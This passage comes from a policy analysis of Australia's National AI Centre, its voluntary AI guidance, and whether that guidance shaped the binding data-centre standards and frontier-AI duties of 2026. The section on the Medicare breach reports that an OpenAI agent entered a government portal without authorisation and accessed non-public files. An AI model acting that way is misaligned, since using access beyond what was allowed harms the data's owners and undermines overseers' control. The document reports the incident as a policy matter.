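Documents such as supplier contracts would be better evidence that firms follow the guidance than survey answers. A contract that required compliance with the standard would show that a company was willing to negotiate over it, and the supplier could lose money by ignoring the requirement. Download counts, like the centre's other counts of activity, would be weaker evidence.

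In the 2025 index, 48% of organisations using generative AI had policies on it and had told their employees about them. The centre provides an AI policy template, but these organisations could equally have started from an international standard or a law firm's draft. Searching published policies for the template's wording would at least show who had copied it.

A case study of the Commonwealth Bank in the Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell whether a firm is following the centre's guidance. The report prints the text of guardrail 10, on engaging stakeholders, beside the bank's account of its responsible AI work. But the bank describes its own principles and toolkit, and it had given the centre input on responsible AI, so some of the influence ran from the bank to the centre. A large bank with more than 2,000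 machine-learning models would need its own rules in any case.

The same report is less encouraging about training, which both the standard and the new guidance recommend. Of its 344 respondents, 64% said their organisations had not yet offered any AI training program, and almost half had received no training themselves. The centre supported this survey too.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

The case for voluntary practices is strongest for small firms that use AI in low-risk ways. A café that drafts its menus with a chatbot does not need a formal audit. Under the guidance, it can start with a few simple steps and add more as its use of AI grows. *The 10 guardrails*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the standard created no new legal duties. A firm could therefore try part of it without risking a penalty. The centre also rewrote the standard after just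 over a year, which is quick compared with most legislation.

Much of the published praise comes from organisations with some connection to the work. The Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* strongly supports guidance that the institute helped to write. *Australia's AI blueprint to build trust and drive innovation*, an opinion piece from the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, calls it a "pivotal shift from abstract principles to practical governance". The committee had advised on the original standard. Both organisations may well be right that the guidance is clear, but their praise doesn't show that firms follow it.

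In 2024 firms also had a commercial reason to follow the voluntary standard, because its first nine guardrails closely matched those the government was proposing to make mandatory for high-risk AI. *Responsible use of AI*, a note from the law firm MinterEllison (Read, Evans and colleagues, 2024), advised organisations to start aligning with the standard to prepare for regulation. This reason to act early held only while firms expected the guardrails to become mandatory.

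The surveys partly support the main objection, that firms left to choose will adopt the easy practices. Forming a committee is easier than monitoring a live system for drift, and it was more than twice as common in the self-assessment. But the most common practice in the 2025 index, at 49%, was keeping comprehensive documentation of AI development, which is a lot of work. Assessing a vendor's claims about its AI was among the least common, at 21%, although asking a supplier for proof of testing can take a single email and is among the first steps the centre suggests. About two-thirds of organisations used AI from outside vendors, so at most 31% of those users could have assessed the claims.

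Judging the supplier's answer is the harder part. The Governance Institute of Australia makes a good case that small businesses cannot provide the same governance assurances as large corporations, and that government may need laws covering the design of AI products instead. A firm with 30 staff and one vacancy would have too few applicants to detect any but the most blatant bias in a hiring tool, however carefully it followed the guidance, whereas the vendor could test the tool once for all its customers.

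## How far the centre has shaped Australian AI rules

In 2024 the government proposed making most of the centre's recommended practices compulsory for high-risk AI, but it dropped the plan in 2025. The binding rules the government is now drafting respond mainly to the power and water needs of data centres and to a security breach by an OpenAI agent. There is little sign that the centre helped shape them.

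### The mandatory guardrails of 2024

On 5 September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposal for mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment on the proposal. The voluntary and mandatory guardrails differed mainly in the tenth. The voluntary version asked organisations to engage stakeholders, while the mandatory version would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules.

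The centre and its outside partners seem to have taken ideas the government was already considering and turned them into steps that firms could try before any law arrived. In January 2024, while the centre was still part of CSIRO, the government promised both a voluntary standard and an expert group to advise on mandatory guardrails. The two lists then came out on the same day, so neither was clearly the model for the other, and their overlap doesn't show that the centre had drafted a future law.

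The influence of the centre's research is clearer in Parliament. A Senate committee on adopting AI used the centre's 2023 study of the Australian AI sector for an overview of the industry in its report's chapter *Developing the AI industry in Australia*. The study helped senators judge the industry's size, which is different from helping them decide what a law should require.

In its *Final report* (2024), the committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. It also wanted the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed with the majority. In their *Dissenting report*, they wanted any framework to protect cyber security and intellectual property without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

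### The National AI Plan and the advisory body

The government did not introduce the law the committee wanted. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the final report. It kept existing laws as the foundation while promoting responsible practices.

In the National AI Plan of December 2025, ministers chose to keep existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields and to add targeted laws where the government finds a need. The plan's section *Keep Australians safe* makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms. Six weeks before the plan, the centre had published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which those organisations could use as a starting point.

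By then Tim Ayres had replaced Husic as minister, and the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had argued against new AI laws. In an August 2025 interim report, the commission recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails while the government looked for gaps in existing law. In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it supports AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, because poorly designed rules could stifle the technology. The commission thinks AI is likely to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty.

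That figure is an estimate of what AI might add to the economy. It doesn't show how much a law limited to high-risk uses would reduce that gain, and a law that made people trust AI more could even increase it. Still, the commission's advice explains the end of the mandatory guardrails more directly than anything the centre published.

In 2025 the government also abandoned the permanent AI advisory body that it had funded alongside the centre in the 2024 budget. The body would have given outside experts a permanent way to advise ministers. On 25 November 2025 the government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) gave the institute, rather than the centre, the job of making technical assessments and working with other countries on AI safety. Without the new institute, the loss of the advisory body might have made the centre's advice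 more important.

### Mandatory standards and the Office of AI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course on 15 July 2026 by promising mandatory Australian Standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the change "significant". Albanese also set up the Office of AI in his own department to coordinate work across government on drafting the standards.

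The promised standards mostly concern large data centres. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, operators will have to underwrite new power supply for their sites, pay their full share of connection costs, reduce power use when the grid needs it and use water efficiently. The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. These measures would place no new obligations on a firm that uses a chatbot to write quotes for customers.

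In the same release, the government said the standards would build on its Data Centre Expectations. *From Principles to Power Points* (2026), by the law firm Clayton Utz, also traces the standards directly to those expectations, which the government had published in March as a non-binding document. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the Office of AI as coordinating the standards' design. The government therefore turned voluntary guidance into a basis for binding rules within four months, but the guidance was not the centre's.

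Neither the July release nor the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* web page mentions the centre. This is only weak evidence that the centre wasn't involved, since short public documents rarely credit everyone who helped. Its staff may still have contributed, because the office works closely with the industry department. The explicit reference to the Data Centre Expectations is better evidence of where the standards came from.

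Other groups were pressing for action before July. The philanthropic Minderoo Foundation brought AI safety, economics and national security experts to Parliament House on 14 May, and three ministers attended, including Ayres and the Deputy Prime Minister, according to the foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026). The roundtable shows that ministers were hearing about AI safety from people outside the centre, but it doesn't prove that the experts changed ministers' minds. In August the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders agreed that the energy, water and land use of large data centres needed managing (National Cabinet, 2026).

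### The Medicare breach and the November duties

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed files in a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026). The agent was not authorised to enter the portal, and some of the files were not public. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" but described its direct consequences as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

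The government commissioned a rapid review, and a parliamentary committee already studying AI also examined the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced new duties for companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, and a regulator with power to enforce those duties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presented the regulator as a response to the incident.

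The Prime Minister's release, *New Australian AI safety and security protections*, contains six duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The table compares the main requirements that news outlets reported with the closest guardrails in the centre's 2024 standard.

| Duty for frontier AI companies | Closest voluntary guardrail | Main difference |
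|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | 2. Identify and reduce risks | Little apparent difference in subject |
| Keep security controls in place during development and deployment | 3. Protect AI systems and manage data quality | Written for the companies that build frontier models |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | 4. Test AI before use and monitor it afterwards | Outsiders do the testing |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | 8. Share information along the AI supply chain | The government receives the information |
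| Keep disclosing a safety and security framework | 1. Set up and publish an accountability process | Covers safety measures as well as who is accountable |

White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists additional cybersecurity safeguards. These may be the sixth duty or overlap with the security controls.

The November duties and the centre's guidance cover many of the same subjects, but that doesn't show that the duties draw on the guidance, because almost any set of AI safety rules covers risk, security and testing. The closest match to the November list is probably the European Union's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which also uses the term "safety and security framework" and covers outside evaluation, security and the reporting of serious incidents. The two strongest requirements in the November duties, outside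 testing and reports to government, are also the furthest from the voluntary standard.

The breach was not a failure of the centre's guidance in the ordinary sense, because the centre mainly advises Australian organisations that use AI, and this agent was the American developer OpenAI's own. The October 2025 guidance included advice for developers on testing for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI had no legal duty to follow it. It is hard to say whether the 2024 guardrails would have helped. They would have needed to apply to work done overseas and to cover a model still in training, as Kwon's account of the company's new monitoring suggests this one was.

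None of the new duties is in force. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches of the rules. But the review itself creates no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. The government expects to legislate the AI standards in early 2027 and says they will include the frontier duties. On 10 November it had not set a date to introduce the legislation on those duties, and ten days later EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned.

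### Who does what now

Three other bodies now have, or will have, a part in AI policy that might be confused with the centre's.

| Body | Location | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre | Industry department | Helps organisations adopt AI and use it responsibly |
| AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Tests AI systems, monitors risks and publishes research |
| Office of AI | Prime Minister's department | Coordinates the design of standards and legislation |
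| AI safety regulator | Not yet set up | Would enforce the duties of frontier AI companies |

The centre should be able to help a small firm work out how to supervise a hiring tool. The government would instead ask the institute whether the model underneath that tool can break into a computer network. The institute would also carry out the independent safety assessments announced in November. *Australia establishes new institute to strengthen AI safety* (2025), an official notice, said the institute would work with the centre, so the centre could turn the institute's findings into advice for businesses. But this division leaves the centre with little formal role in writing or enforcing rules for AI developers.

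Other ministers are also responsible for parts of AI policy. A week after the July speech, several of them set out AI safety priorities that included a digital duty of care, privacy reform, workplace safety and "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price.

### What the parliamentary committee recommended

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took up the Medicare breach. Parliament had established the committee in August 2026 on the opposition's initiative, according to the Coalition's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of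 training them in Australia.

Critics accused the government of vetting that letter before the committee sent it, and one senator was concerned about interference, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). If the government did vet it, the letter is weaker evidence of independent pressure from Parliament, because ministers could have softened advice addressed to their own leader.

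The final report followed in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee supported an AI safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, and payment for creators whose work trains AI models. It noted that Albanese had already announced a safety regulator. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* added that members supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so.

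The committee found that SMEs, the centre's main audience, want to use AI more but lack the money and capacity. In Recommendation 44, it asks the government to work with unions and industry so that organisations, especially SMEs, and their workers gain from AI. It also recommends programs and awareness campaigns for SMEs on how AI could benefit a business.

Dynamic Business' account of these recommendations doesn't mention the centre, even though raising awareness of AI's benefits is a large part of the centre's job. The committee may have wanted the centre to run the campaigns, or it may have thought that existing efforts were not enough. The recommendations fit either explanation, so they are neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the centre.

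### Judgements of the government's approach

Outside commentators have argued mostly about government policy as a whole, and rarely about the centre. Good Ancestors is a charity that works on long-term risks and helps to organise the campaign group Australians for AI Safety. In August 2025, nearly ten months before the Medicare breach, its *Horizon 2* (2025) urged the government to address AI risks in the national cyber security strategy. Australians for AI Safety had asked in an open letter that year for an AI safety institute and a law with mandatory guardrails. The government created the institute within months, but it rejected a general AI law and has since proposed binding duties for a much narrower group of companies. Neither group appears to have published an assessment of the centre.

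Academics were more divided about the July standards. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI*, considered softer standards a good starting point and in line with international trends. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, welcomed the new energy but questioned whether the priorities were coherent. Fraser's concern seems reasonable because so many ministers and agencies are now involved, though the Office of AI exists partly to coordinate them.

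The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, expected the Office of AI to create more bureaucracy. The assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, replied that Albanese was bringing national leadership to the issue, while the independent MP Allegra Spender supported the move but wished it had come earlier (The New Daily, 2026). All three were discussing the government's plans, not the centre.

After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing high-risk models and investigating incidents. The society has a professional interest in the answer, but a duty to allow independent evaluation does little if few people can carry one out. Technology company leaders who spoke to Dynamic Business for *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the parliamentary committee's recommendations a solid start if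 the government acts on them.

### Did the centre's guidance lead to binding rules or delay them?

The centre appears to have had the most influence on a proposal that the government abandoned. The best evidence that it gave later rules their vocabulary and content is the 2024 proposal, in which nine of the ten mandatory guardrails were close to the voluntary ones. The voluntary standard also gave businesses some practice with the ideas. But the mandatory guardrails never became law, and the centre itself replaced the ten-guardrail format in October 2025. The July standards have another acknowledged source, and the November duties share only general themes with the guidance.

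The other reading is that voluntary guidance made it easier to put off binding law. When the government finally answered the Senate committee, it could point to responsible practices it was already promoting. It also kept relying on voluntary practice after the 2025 Responsible AI Index found hardly any improvement since the standard came out. Ministers could show that they were acting on AI risks without facing the political difficulty of passing a new law.

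Husic released the voluntary standard together with a plan for binding rules, so delay was not the original intention. The Productivity Commission would presumably have opposed those rules even without the centre, and ministers could still have cited the older AI Ethics Principles. No public document seems to show a minister deciding against a law because the centre's guidance was available. The guidance probably made the delay easier to defend, but there is much less reason to think it caused the delay.

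The second interpretation better explains where the pressure for binding rules came from. Disputes over electricity and water for data centres created some of this pressure, as did demands for outside testing and prompt reporting after the Medicare breach. The case for the centre's influence will be stronger if the forthcoming bill or its explanatory memorandum, which sets out the bill's purpose for Parliament, cites the Guidance for AI Adoption or reuses its definitions.
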